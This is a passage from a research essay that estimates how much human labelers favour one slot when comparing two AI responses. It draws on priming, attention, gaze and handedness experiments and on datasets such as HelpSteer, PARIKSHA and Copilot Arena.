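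A second experiment used a small arrow as the prime, shown for 14 ms and then masked by a larger arrow around it. When the larger arrow was double-headed, participants could choose either key. Eleven people chose the primed key on 58.9% of these free trials. Another thirteen, whose brain activity the researchers recorded, chose it on 59.2%. Neither group did reliably better than chance when later asked which way the small arrows had pointed. Participants in the first experiment detected the hidden digits slightly better than chance, but those who detected them best were not noticeably more biased.

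Kiesel and colleagues sorted the second group's free choices by speed, divided them into fifths, and found that the bias was concentrated in the fast responses.

| Speed of response | Share choosing the primed key |
| --- | --- |
| Fastest fifth | 65.5% |
| Second fifth | 65.7% |
| Middle fifth | 60.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 51.0% |
| Slowest fifth | 50.2% |

Sorting the responses by speed produces some of this pattern by itself, so the result supports the prediction about speed less directly than it appears to. A prime speeds up choices that agree with it and delays those that don't, so agreeing choices would be more common among the fast responses even if the prime changed nobody's choice. But if sorting produced the whole pattern, agreement with the prime would have to fall below 50% among the slow responses to compensate. It doesn't, so the prime did change some choices. It is harder to tell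 from the table how quickly the prime's influence wears off.

The brain recordings suggest why the primes failed so often. When people chose the key that the prime did not favour, their motor areas began preparing that key as early as about 100 ms after the prime appeared. Kiesel and colleagues infer that in these trials people had already decided, and the prime could only slow them down. A labeler who has decided before an event occurs would presumably also click a few milliseconds later but produce the same label.

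Priming can also push choices away from the primed response. Kiesel and colleagues describe an experiment published by Schlaghecken and Eimer in 2004 that also used hidden arrows and a free-choice signal. People tended to choose the primed key when the interval between the prime and the signal was 16 ms, but to avoid it when the interval was 166 ms. Kiesel and colleagues point out that this reversal may be specific to the arrows and masks in that experiment, and they found a bias toward the primed key at 100 ms with different materials. Still, the reversal makes it harder to predict which response a labeler will favour from the side on which an event appears.

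Mattler and Palmer report in *Time course of free-choice priming effects explained by a simple accumulator model* that priming follows the same time course in free choices as in choices with a correct answer. In their model, activation for each response builds up towards a threshold. In a model of this type, a prime that gives one response a head start can either slow a choice or change it. When a visible target determines the correct key, it usually overcomes a head start for the wrong key, but the response is delayed. In a free choice, there is no target to overcome the head start, so it can decide which key is pressed. This is the best support for inferring a bias in choices from an effect on response speed.

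Whether this priming effect applies to labeling depends on why the primes influenced people's choices. Klapp and Haas (2005), in *Nonconscious Influence of Masked Stimuli on Response Selection*, again found that people tended to choose against a hidden arrow, but only when the free-choice trials were mixed with trials in which a visible arrow told them how to respond. The hidden arrows influenced choices because people were already following a rule about arrows. Labelers have no such rule about replies that start first or flash. Location may not need a rule, since the automatic route in the Simon effect works without one, but the arrow and digit experiments cannot show this because their primes indicated a key by meaning and not by location.

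Janczyk, Naefgen and Kunde (2020), in *Are freely chosen actions generated by stimulus codes or effect codes?*, did use location. Thirty-two people learned to press a key once or twice depending on whether a square appeared above or below the centre. After each response, a square appeared on the left or the right. In some free-choice trials, a square flashed near the centre for 20 to 40 ms, and people could choose either response. They followed the learned rule for its vertical position 68.6% of the time. Its horizontal position, which only resembled the consequence of a response, had no reliable influence (51.2%). The 68.6% figure probably includes trials in which people saw the square well enough to follow the rule. The responses also had no left or right side, so the experiment did not test whether people naturally tend to respond towards a stimulus.

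Other kinds of preparation shift free choices by similar amounts. In *The role of effect grouping in free-choice response selection*, Janczyk and Kunde (2014) had students prepare to move one finger and then, on some trials, choose freely between two fingers of the other hand. The students tended to choose the matching finger, such as the left index finger after preparing the right one. This tendency disappeared in blocks where they had to avoid the finger indicated by the cue. *Momentary Conscious Pairing Eliminates Unconscious-Stimulus Influences on Task Selection* reports a small shift towards tasks that people had earlier performed after a particular hidden shape.

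Converting the percentages to log-odds makes them comparable with b.

| Experiment | Choices in the primed direction | Push in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiesel and colleagues, hidden digits | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| Kiesel and colleagues, hidden arrows | 58.9% and 59.2% | 0.36 and 0.37 |
| *Momentary Conscious Pairing*, hidden shapes | 54.7% | 0.19 |
| Janczyk and Kunde, prepared finger | 58.9% | 0.36 |
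| Janczyk and colleagues, square above or below | 68.6% | 0.78 |

A push of 0.36 on every comparison would give a net preference for one slot of about 18 points among equally good responses. But the participants had no reason to prefer either key, and they usually chose in well under a second.

### Cues that change the judgement

In two experiments, participants saw a cue flash on one side and then made a judgement about two things shown side by side. The cue affected their choices in both experiments, and the evidence suggests that the response keys did not cause the effect.

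Störmer and Alvarez (2016), in *Attention Alters Perceived Attractiveness*, showed people two faces for 58 ms and asked which was more attractive. A black dot had flashed on the left or right about an eighth of a second before. One face was slightly higher than the other, and people pressed the up or down arrow key to choose the upper or lower face. Because the keys were for up and down, a tendency to press towards the side of the flash could not favour either face.

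The flashed dot still influenced the choice. On trials with two copies of the same face, people chose one copy 51.9% of the time when the dot had appeared on its side and 43.2% when it had appeared on the other. Averaged over both sides, they chose the face beside the dot about 54% of the time. In a second experiment, they chose it 53% of the time with the same delay, but under 51% when the dot came about half a second before the faces, and the effect was no longer statistically reliable. Störmer and Alvarez think the dot drew attention and made the contrast around the eyes look stronger. According to *Attentional Effects on Phenomenological Appearance*, several laboratories have found that such cues change which of two simple patterns people pick as higher in contrast, but researchers still dispute whether the patterns really look different.

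Pleskac, Yu and colleagues, in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, used a task closer to a comparison screen. It had separate keys for the left and right options, and people could look at both for as long as they liked. Each option was a circle of flickering dots, which the researchers told participants to think of as a pond of fish. Half of the 61 participants chose the pond they wanted to fish from and earned points for the number of fish that surfaced next. The other half judged which pond had more fish on average. Before the ponds appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 ms on the left, on the right or in the centre, and participants knew it carried no information.

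The cue influenced choices and eye movements more when people were choosing a pond than when they were judging the number of fish. If the cue had only primed a key, it should have influenced both groups equally, since the displays and keys were identical. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that attending to an option raises its value. The cue could also have primed the keys in both groups, but that cannot explain the difference between them.

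So a study showing that labelers favour the reply that flashes or appears first would not establish a Simon effect, because attention should produce the same preference. Moving the buttons would distinguish the two explanations, since the preference should change with the button layout if it comes from a primed response, but not if it comes from a better impression of the text.

### Half a second against seven

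A typical Simon effect with coloured shapes is about 25 ms. That is about 0.4% of the median decision time of seven seconds in Copilot Arena, a tool that shows programmers two code completions to choose between. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is not a good argument by itself, because clicking 25 ms later doesn't change anyone's label. A bias in the labels depends on whether the event still has any influence at the moment of choice.

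In the diffusion model for conflict tasks, location has no effect on a choice that takes several seconds, because the pulse of activation it produces has faded by then. For the slowest pulse that Ellinghaus and colleagues estimated for an irrelevant stimulus beside the target, about 0.04% of the peak remains after two seconds, and less than a trillionth after seven. These figures extrapolate far beyond the quick responses the model was fitted to. The effect also doesn't always shrink when responses are slower. Miller and Franz found a slightly larger effect in the slower half of their trials, although the two halves differed by only 112 ms on average.

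A brief push toward one side could still affect the choice if it has a lasting effect. When two texts are equally good, the labeler has no reason to prefer either, so a small early lead might last until the decision. This is possible in models where accumulated evidence doesn't decay.

A simple random walk shows how much would survive. Suppose evidence wanders up and down at random, and the labeler chooses the first response when it reaches +a and the second when it reaches −a. If an early push moves the starting point from zero to z, the net slot preference is

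D = z / a.

A push worth a tenth of the distance to the threshold gives a lean of ten points. More careful people set the threshold further away, so the same push gives them a smaller lean. The average time to reach a threshold grows with the square of its distance, so a decision that takes 7 seconds instead of 0.4 (17.5 times as long) has a threshold about 4.2 times as far away. The arrows in Kiesel and colleagues' second experiment gave a lean of about 18 points in roughly 0.4 seconds. In a seven-second decision, the same push would give about 4 points if none of it faded. This estimate is generous because it treats all of the 0.4 seconds as decision time and assumes that an event on a labelling screen pushes as hard as an arrow that people have just learned to follow.

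The 4-point figure also applies only to near-ties, and only if the event is on the same side every time. If one comparison in five is a near-tie and 70% of the events favour the same slot, the bias across all comparisons is about a third of a point. The effect would be larger in near-ties that people decide quickly, but in an accumulator model, decisions are normally slow when there is little evidence either way. Quick decisions on near-ties probably come from labelers who have stopped reading.

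The timing could work in one situation. A labeler has read enough of both replies to find them equally good and is waiting, ready to click, for the slower one to finish. Its last words appear on the right, and the labeler clicks within half a second. The length of the comparison then matters little, because the labeler chooses a button only at the end, just after the words appear. The experiments on free choice make a bias of a few points believable here if location primes a free choice as strongly as a hidden arrow does, but none of them tested that.

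## How large position bias is in human preference labels

If labelers share a position bias, they choose one slot more often than the other, whatever the cause of the bias. This surplus is a few percentage points in most published datasets, where the favoured slot varies, but 64 points in one tool for programmers. A surplus can also arise because better responses tend to appear in one slot, so interpreting it requires knowing how the researchers arranged the responses.

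### From a surplus to b

Surplus here means the share of choices for the first slot minus the share for the second, excluding ties. In the formula σ(Δ + b), quality differences cancel over a whole dataset if neither slot tends to hold the better response. Researchers can ensure this by placing responses at random or by counterbalancing, which means showing each response equally often in each slot. Any remaining surplus then comes from b or chance. If they do neither, the surplus reflects both position and content. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of an AI judge, makes the same point about earlier results from models that read every pair in a single order.

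If all the pairs were equally good, b would be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. Position has little effect on pairs with a clear winner, so in real data the same surplus requires a larger b. When b is small,

b ≈ surplus / (1 − a),

where a is the chance that two independent judgements of the same pair agree. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. If an unbiased labeler would choose the first response with probability p, a small b raises that probability by about b·p(1 − p).
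2. Two such labelers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the rise is b times half the rate of disagreement.
3. Each point that the first slot gains is a point that the second slot loses, so the surplus is twice the rise.

If the two responses in each pair are equally good, the agreement rate a is 50% and b is twice the surplus. If a is 70%, which is between the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their early labels, b is 3.3 times the surplus.

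### One order per pair

Wang and colleagues report that annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of the 9,125 tasks in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the remaining tasks, the judgements averaged to zero. The 5.1-point gap is more than five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation), so chance is a poor explanation. The design cannot separate the effects of position and content, because annotators saw each pair in only one order and the better models' responses may not have been split evenly between the two positions.

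Excluding the zeros, Response 2 won 53.3% of the time, 6.5 points more than Response 1. If position caused the whole gap, b would be −0.13 if the responses in each pair were equally good, and about −0.22 at 70% agreement. Both values assume that each label is one person's choice. Each label is actually an average of three judgements, and combining judgements can enlarge a bias that annotators share. For example, if three people each have a 52% chance of choosing Response 2, their majority chooses it 53% of the time.

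Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or the response that annotators read later may have made a stronger impression. The helpfulness ratings that annotators gave each response separately, before comparing the two, are a useful clue. Response 2 got the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This 5.4-point gap is slightly larger than the gap in preferences.

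A pull towards one response key cannot readily explain the ratings, because people score both responses on the same five-point scale and no score is tied to Response 2. The gaps in both ratings and preferences would be explained if stronger models appeared more often as Response 2, or if people are more generous to whatever they read second. The ratings are not an independent check on the preferences, because someone who has just rated Response 2 higher will usually choose it. The correlation between the two measures was 0.90.

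Most of the surplus comes from mild preferences. Annotators called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. For the two stronger grades together, the shares were 23.1% and 21.7%. We would expect this if some annotators saw no real difference, had no button for a tie and settled on Response 2. If the second responses were better by a constant amount, or if a constant b acted on the whole scale, the surplus should have been proportionally larger among strong preferences, because shifting a bell-shaped distribution changes its tails most. The pattern therefore points to tie-breaking in particular. But uneven placement can also produce it, for instance if a model that was usually a little better than its rival often came second.

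*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor dataset of over 40,000 pairs, with responses from 17 models, rated on the same scale. It reports the mean preference for each kind of task. A positive mean indicates that annotators favoured Response 2 on average. The standard errors below are calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Tasks | Pairs | Mean preference | Standard error |
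| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 18,638 | +0.030 | 0.015 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | +0.023 | 0.029 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 0.020 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | +0.042 | 0.019 |
| All of HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.010 |
| HelpSteer2, for comparison | 9,125 | +0.065 | 0.018 |

The overall mean is almost exactly zero only because a clear lean towards Response 1 in the code tasks offsets weaker leans towards Response 2 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues call the position bias low because the means are small relative to the standard deviations, which are about 2. But a standard deviation measures how much preferences vary from pair to pair, and a small mean can be clearly different from zero even when preferences vary a lot. The mean for code, −0.128, is six standard errors from zero. Preferences on code tasks cluster around a strength of two, so this mean corresponds to a surplus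 of very roughly six points for Response 1, about as large as the surplus in HelpSteer2 but in the opposite direction.

A fixed habit of clicking one side should not reverse between general questions and programming questions. Scale AI managed the annotators for both, and they used the same rating scale. But the code tasks required software engineering experience, so the annotators were different people, and the two groups may have had opposite habits. Uneven placement of models between left and right seems the simpler explanation, and Wang and colleagues again name it as a possible cause.

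### The same pair in both orders

Researchers can remove the confound by showing a pair twice and swapping the slots the second time. Someone who chooses the first slot both times has chosen a different response each time. Position bias can produce this pattern, but so can inconsistency. A person who tosses a coin for each answer will, on average, choose the first slot twice in 25% of pairs and the second slot twice in another 25%, without favouring either.

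Let F be the share of pairs in which a judge chooses the first slot twice, and S the share in which they choose the second slot twice. In all other pairs, the judge chooses the same response both times, and so chooses each slot once. The surplus for the first slot is therefore F − S. Three hypothetical judges show why this difference matters more than F or S alone.

| Judge | First slot twice (F) | Second slot twice (S) | Same response twice | Surplus for first slot |
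| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 points |
| Judges with some care | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 points |
| Judges with more care but leans | 20% | 5% | 75% | 15 points |

The last judge is the most consistent of the three and the only one with a net bias. *JEV versus LLMs* reports a real example. Swapping the options changed its AI judge's choice about equally often in two studies (8.8% and 8.5% of pairs), but the judge favoured the second option in one study and had almost no net bias in the other.

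Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced CoBBLEr in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. The benchmark mainly measures biases in AI judges, but they also recruited 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker judged fifteen pairs of answers in both orders, choosing the answer that better fitted the question and a reference answer. The interface had no tie button, and the instructions told workers to open System A's answer first and System B's second.

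The human score for order bias was 0.20, while random choice gave 0.24 for the first slot and 0.25 for the second. Koo and colleagues conclude that people are biased, but less so than the AI judges on average. But the score is the larger of F and S, and they do not report which one it is or the value of the other, which could be anything from 0 to 0.20. The surplus could therefore be zero, or as large as 20 points towards either slot. A score below that of random choice does not rule out a bias, since the leaning judge in the table would also score 0.20.

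### How often people repeat their own choice

For labelers who are trying to judge, a better baseline than random choice is how often they repeat their own choice when nothing about the pair has changed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this in a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on remembered personal details. Participants saw Response A and Response B side by side and could rate either one slightly or much better, or rate them about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

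| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 32% may not all be reversals, because some people may have changed to "about the same". With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. If the responses stayed in the same positions, a stable preference for one position would have raised agreement slightly by pushing people towards the same response both times.

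Suppose a labeler with this level of consistency and no net lean judged each pair in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. The labeler would choose the same slot twice in about 32% of pairs, 16% for each slot. The human score of 0.20 in CoBBLEr is only four points above that 16%. Some excess is likely by chance, because the published score is the larger of two numbers that both vary randomly. The two studies also differ too much to subtract one figure from the other directly. CoBBLEr's workers saw both orders in one session, when they could still remember their first answer, and they had a reference answer to guide them.

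A cleaner experiment would show the same people some pairs again in the original order and others with the order swapped. The unswapped repeats would measure ordinary inconsistency, and any additional changes in the swapped pairs would come from position. *JEV versus LLMs* did this with its AI judge, which picked the same winner in 98.6% of identical repeats, so most of the changes after a swap were due to order. People are far less consistent, so a study of human labelers would need many more pairs to detect an effect of the same size.

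### A large study with exchanged options

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. For each of 21,690 pairs of responses, three annotators chose the first response, the second or a tie. The majority choice became the result, and if all three disagreed, the pair counted as a tie. The annotators worked on smartphones, so the responses probably appeared one above the other. They also had to record a spoken reason for each choice, which should discourage careless answers.

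Watts and colleagues had each model supply Response A and Response B equally often, and annotators showed no particular preference for either position. The researchers also repeated about 2,000 pairs, a tenth of the original set, with the positions swapped. The verdict stayed the same in over 90% of cases.

This result limits how large the position effect can be. If fewer than 10% of the verdicts changed, the surplus must be under ten points, even if every change favoured the same slot. That limits b to about 0.20 when the pairs are equally good and about 0.33 at 70% agreement. The real effect is probably well below these limits, because some of the changes must be ordinary inconsistency and the overall split between A and B was even.

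However, the limit applies to the majority verdicts of three people, and their judgments were unusually easy to repeat. Individual annotators agreed with one another about 70% of the time. If three new people with that rate of agreement had judged each swapped pair, their majority would have matched the earlier one roughly 85% of the time at best. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that annotators recognised some of the material. There were only twenty questions in each language, and annotators compared every model's answer with every other model's answer to the same question. An annotator who has read an answer a dozen times may have a settled opinion of it, whichever side it appears on, whereas most labelers see a response only once.

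The tie option in PARIKSHA also reduced the number of forced choices that position could influence. HelpSteer2's annotators had no such option, and PARIKSHA's results do not show how they would have behaved if the responses had swapped positions.

### Even splits and uneven ones

An even split in a dataset sometimes results from how researchers prepared it. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combines 27,734 comparisons from three public datasets, including one with votes from Chatbot Arena, and reports that people preferred Response B almost exactly 50% of the time, while three AI judges preferred it more often. On its own, the even split seems to show that people have no position bias.

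The percentage of human choices for B does not measure position bias, because Wedgwood and colleagues randomly assigned the responses to A and B after people had made their choices. Even if every labeler had always clicked on the left-hand response, the shuffled dataset would show about 50% for B. With this many comparisons, chance would typically move that figure by only 0.3 points. The percentages for the AI judges do measure position bias, because those judges read the responses in the shuffled order.

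Randomising the order of options can also leave an imbalance in the items that people judge. *PerSo* (2026), a persuasion benchmark in which judges choose between two persuaders, randomised their order, but in most of the items that the human annotators judged, the correct answer happened to come second. An accurate annotator would therefore choose the second option more often than the first, and the paper warns against treating the share of human choices for each position as pure position bias. This problem becomes less likely as the number of pairs grows.

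### Copilot Arena

The largest surplus comes from a working tool, the extension for a popular code editor described in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, and pressing Shift and Tab together accepts the bottom one. A user who likes neither keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes this way.

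Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reported in 2024 that users had chosen the top suggestion in 82% of the first 10,000 or so votes. The tool places the models at random and waits until both suggestions are ready before showing either, so differences in model quality or speed can't explain the preference for the top. An 82% share corresponds to a b of about 1.5. With a position effect of that size, the bottom suggestion has an even chance of being chosen only if it would win an unbiased comparison at odds of about 4.5 to 1.

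Arena also reports how often each of two models was chosen in each position, so b can be calculated separately from quality. By the formula, the log-odds of choosing a model are Δ + b when it is on top and Δ − b when it is at the bottom. Half the difference between these log-odds is b, and their average is Δ, the model's typical lead over its rivals.

| Model | Chosen when on top | Chosen when at the bottom | Δ | b |
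| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% | −0.09 | 1.83 |

If the position effect were constant, the two values of b would be about equal. Arena's researchers were surprised that position affected the models differently. The two models did almost equally well when shown on top, but users chose Sonnet nearly twice as often as Gemini Flash when each was shown at the bottom.

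Perhaps some users accept the top suggestion without considering the other, while the rest compare the two fairly. The first group's share of the votes would then equal a model's share of votes when shown on top minus its share when shown at the bottom, because fair comparisons contribute equally to both. The result is 63% for Sonnet and 72% for Gemini Flash. These figures should also be equal, so this version is too simple as well, but both calculations imply that position decides a large part of the votes.

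Arena takes the median decision time of seven seconds as evidence that users read the suggestions and do not just press Tab by instinct. Chi and colleagues go a little further and infer that users considered both suggestions. Seven seconds is too long for a reflex, but a user could easily spend it reading only the top suggestion and checking that it fits the code.

The 82% figure should not be applied to ordinary preference labeling, because labelers must compare two responses, whereas programmers want usable code and can accept the first suggestion that works. Accepting the bottom suggestion also takes an extra key, which may explain part of the bias. The figure is of little use as evidence about the Simon effect, because one suggestion appears above the other and both shortcuts use the same Tab key. It does show that position can dominate human choices between AI outputs under some conditions,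 even when placement is random and people have several seconds to decide.

### The estimates on one scale

The next table converts the main figures to b, where positive values favour the first or top slot. The values for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are correct only if position caused the entire surplus, so they are closer to upper limits than to estimates.

| Source | Surplus | b with equally good pairs | b allowing for differences in quality | Separates position from content? |
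| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 6.5 points for second | −0.13 | −0.22 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 code | About 6 points for first | 0.13 | 0.21 | No |
| Koo and colleagues | 0 to 20 points, direction unknown | 0 to 0.41 either way | 0 to 0.7 either way | Yes, but only one of two rates is public |
| Watts and colleagues | Under 10 points | Under 0.20 either way | Under 0.33 either way | Yes |
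| Arena, Copilot Arena | 64 points for top | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.8 | Yes |

The fourth column uses 70% agreement, except for Copilot Arena, where the values come from the two models above. If HelpSteer2's b were −0.22, annotators would choose Response 2 about 55% of the time when the responses were equally good, a net slot preference of 11 points. That is more than the Simon effect could plausibly cause, since even the generous estimate for a seven-second decision was about 4 points. If position caused only half of HelpSteer2's surplus, the net preference among equally good responses would still be about 5 points. But position may have caused none of it, and the better-controlled data from PARIKSHA are compatible with a b of zero.

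### Chatbot Arena's public votes

Chatbot Arena could provide a much more precise estimate for a side-by-side layout. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanies a public release of about 140,000 votes from 2025. Each row lists two models, model_a and model_b, and records whether the user preferred one, declared a tie or called both bad. The post examines topics, languages, writing style and changes in the models' scores, but does not report how often model_a beat model_b.

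Anyone can count this from the file. The result would measure position bias if the site assigns models to A and B at random and always shows A on the same side. The first vote in each session is the safest place to start, and these votes make up about 70% of the total. Users can continue a conversation after voting. After a tie, each new model receives the earlier response from its own side as context, so one side can keep an advantage unrelated to its position. First votes avoid this problem, and there are enough of them to measure the surplus to within about one point, even if a third are ties.

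The later votes could reveal habits that cancel out in the total. After a vote with a winner, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning response as context, so neither side inherits an advantage. Session numbers in the file link successive votes that usually come from one person. If some users habitually favour the left and others the right, people who chose A on one vote should choose A on the next more often than people who chose B do.

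## Other explanations of position bias, and how to tell them apart

A count of votes can show that people favour one side or slot, but not why. Psychologists and marketing researchers found position effects in choices between snacks, stockings and job applicants long before anyone compared chatbot answers, and most of their explanations don't involve a primed response key. The explanations differ on which answer benefits and on whether slower, more careful judgement should weaken the bias, so an experiment could separate them. Nobody seems to have run a suitable one on preference labels.

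### Stockings, menus and reading order

In two shop studies described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by which of four garments in a row was of the best quality. They had tried to vary the smell of the garments, without success, and instead found one of the best-known position effects by accident. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups chose the rightmost article disproportionately often, and people preferred the rightmost stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one.

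Odds of four to one are a log-odds of about 1.4, close to the position effect in Copilot Arena. The sample was small, but the task resembles a forced choice between two equally good responses, because people had to pick a winner and the options differed only in position. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Either way, labelers' own reports would be weak evidence of whether the layout influenced them.

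Nisbett and Wilson guess that people followed their usual shopping habit of looking around before choosing, so they passed over the garments on the left, which they saw early, in favour of those they saw later. If so, the effect depends on the order of inspection, and people who start at the right-hand end should favour the left.

*Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (Bar-Hillel, 2019) reports that people favour the middle when they take one of several identical goods from a shelf. But a student of Bar-Hillel's found, in a laboratory and in a real restaurant, that dishes sold slightly better at the beginning or end of a menu. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people have to read a menu, so they take in the dishes one after another even though the page shows them all at once, and the first and last items in a series have an advantage. Bar-Hillel's earlier review, *Position Effects in Choice From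 Simultaneous Displays* (2015), adds that first place is the best position on a ballot.

Researchers still disagree about why people prefer items in the middle of a shelf. Bar-Hillel thinks the middle attracts more attention and is easier to reach, while *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* favours the explanation that people use a rule of thumb that the best items are in the centre. This dispute doesn't apply to comparisons of two responses, because they have no middle.

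Two chatbot answers are more like dishes on a menu than cans on a shelf, because the labeler has to read them. But the menu result, an advantage for the first and last items, doesn't predict which response gains in a pair, where one is first and the other is last. Bar-Hillel leaves the two-option case as an open question. Recency would favour the response read last, because its details are fresher in memory. NVIDIA's researchers suggested that the later response made a stronger impression on their annotators, which would be a recency effect. Primacy would favour the response read first, for instance if it sets a standard and the labeler reads the other only for reasons to change their mind.

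More careful judgement should weaken both effects. The responses usually stay on the screen, so rereading the first one before choosing removes much of the second's recency advantage. A careful labeler should also consider the second response fully. Long responses are a partial exception, because even a careful reader can't keep several screens of text in mind.

An explanation that allows a bias towards either the first or the second response is hard to refute with counts alone. It fits both the lean towards Response 2 in most of NVIDIA's data and the lean towards Response 1 in the code tasks, but it didn't predict either one.

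### Where people look

People can also favour an option because they look at it first, last or longest. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, tracked the eyes of 39 hungry people who each made 100 choices between a snack on the left and one on the right. People looked left first on 74% of trials, regardless of which snack they liked better. Those who looked left first more often tended to choose the left snack more often. The correlation was 0.38, but with only 39 people, the true value could plausibly range from about 0.07 to 0.62.

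Their model is a random walk like the one used above for the Simon effect. A running total starts at zero, and the person chooses left when it reaches +1 and right when it reaches −1. In each millisecond, the total changes on average by

- d(r_left − θ·r_right) while the person looks at the left snack,
- d(θ·r_left − r_right) while the person looks at the right snack.

Here r is how much the person likes each snack, d sets how fast the total changes, and θ discounts the rating of the snack the person is not looking at. With θ at 1, where people look makes no difference. The best fit had θ at 0.3 and d at 0.0002. If someone rates both snacks at 7, the total rises by 0.0002 × (7 − 2.1), or about 0.001, per millisecond while they look left. Half a second of looking left moves the total about halfway to the threshold for choosing left, and an equally long look to the right undoes this.

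The formula also predicts that the effect of looking reverses when the options are bad. If both are rated −5, looking left pushes the total towards *right*, because the person is taking in how much they dislike the left one. Labelers who spend most of their time on one of two poor responses should therefore tend to pick the other, whereas a pull towards a key would not reverse when the responses are poor.

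A recent reanalysis of the snack data, co-written by one of the model's inventors, casts doubt on the model. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tested two new predictions. If looking at a snack magnifies its value, people's last look should matter more when they like both snacks a lot, but it didn't. The model also implies that people who choose the snack they had rated lower must have spent an unusually large share of the time looking at it, but the data showed no reliable sign of this. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people often decide first and then look at the snack they are about to select, which would make the last look partly a result of the choice. This does not fully explain why people look longer overall at what they choose, so they conclude that gaze probably reflects both the decision and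 what follows it.

Experiments that control where people look, or for how long, are better evidence of whether looking affects choice. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) pooled such experiments on choices between two options.

| What the experimenters controlled | Choices of the favoured option | 95% interval | Push in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
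| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3% to 56.0% | 0.16 |
| Last look | 53.2% | 51.8% to 54.7% | 0.13 |
| First look | 50.7% | 49.7% to 51.6% | 0.03 |

The true effects may be slightly smaller, because Bhatnagar and Orquin found signs of mild publication bias. The bottom row matters most for a left-right bias. The most consistent pattern in the snack experiment was that people looked left first, but making people look at an option first hardly changes what they choose.

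The middle row's close match to the 53.3% share for Response 2 in HelpSteer2 is probably a coincidence. The experiments controlled which option people looked at last on every trial, whereas labelers may finish on either response. If they finished on Response 2 in 70% of comparisons, the same effect would give it only about 51.3% of the choices. Reading also differs from looking at pictures because longer texts take longer to read, so the advantage of a longer look would go to the longer response, regardless of its position.

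Training can shift attention, and some of the shift carries over into later choices. Gwinn, Leber and Krajbich (2019), in *The spillover effects of attentional learning on value-based choice*, had students search 200 displays for a letter T among Ls. For each student, the T appeared on one side 75% of the time. The students then made 130 choices between snacks they had rated about equally, and they chose the snack on the trained side just under 52% of the time, a shift of 0.07 in log-odds. The correct key in the search task depended on which way the T pointed, not where it was, so the training did not favour either hand. Eye-tracking in a later experiment showed that people tended to look first towards the trained side, and that this influenced their choices.

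The effect is small, but it suggests how the placement of responses in a dataset could cause position bias. If a better model's responses usually appear on the right, labelers may learn to attend to the right and keep doing so when the responses are equally good.

More careful judgement should weaken a gaze bias only if it leads labelers to divide their viewing time more evenly between the two responses. A labeler who takes a minute but spends 50 seconds of it on one response should still be prone to the bias.

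### The dominant hand

Another explanation is handedness. *Spatial metaphors and the design of everyday things* describes how people act more fluently on the side of their dominant hand and tend to like things better when they experience them fluently. Right-handers should therefore come to associate the right with good things, and left-handers the left.

*Specific to Whose Body?* summarises experiments in which Casasanto tested this in 2009. Participants saw two options side by side and chose which product to buy, which applicant to hire or which alien seemed more honest. Right-handers tended to prefer the option on their right, and left-handers the option on their left. The pattern persisted when people answered aloud, which is hard to explain by an effect on the hand that presses a key.

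*Where the 'bad' and the 'good' go* (Yamada, Xue and colleagues, 2024) replicated the simplest of the experiments with 2,222 people in 12 countries. Participants were told about a cartoon character who loves pandas and hates zebras, or the reverse, and then put the good animal in one box and the bad one in the other. Of the right-handers, 61% put the good animal on the right, while 58% of the left-handers put it on the left. Reading direction does not obviously explain the pattern. Hebrew and Persian are both read from right to left, but 65% of right-handers in Israel put the good animal in the right-hand box, compared with 44% in Iran.

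For right-handers, the preference amounts to a log-odds of 0.44, which is larger than most of the estimates for preference labels. But the participants had nothing to judge, because they already knew which animal was good and could put it in either box. The figure is better treated as an upper limit for labelers who can't tell which of two responses is better, since reading two real texts should usually give them some other basis for choosing. Taking longer would reduce the bias only if it helped labelers find a difference between the texts. In a true tie, the association should persist however long they take.

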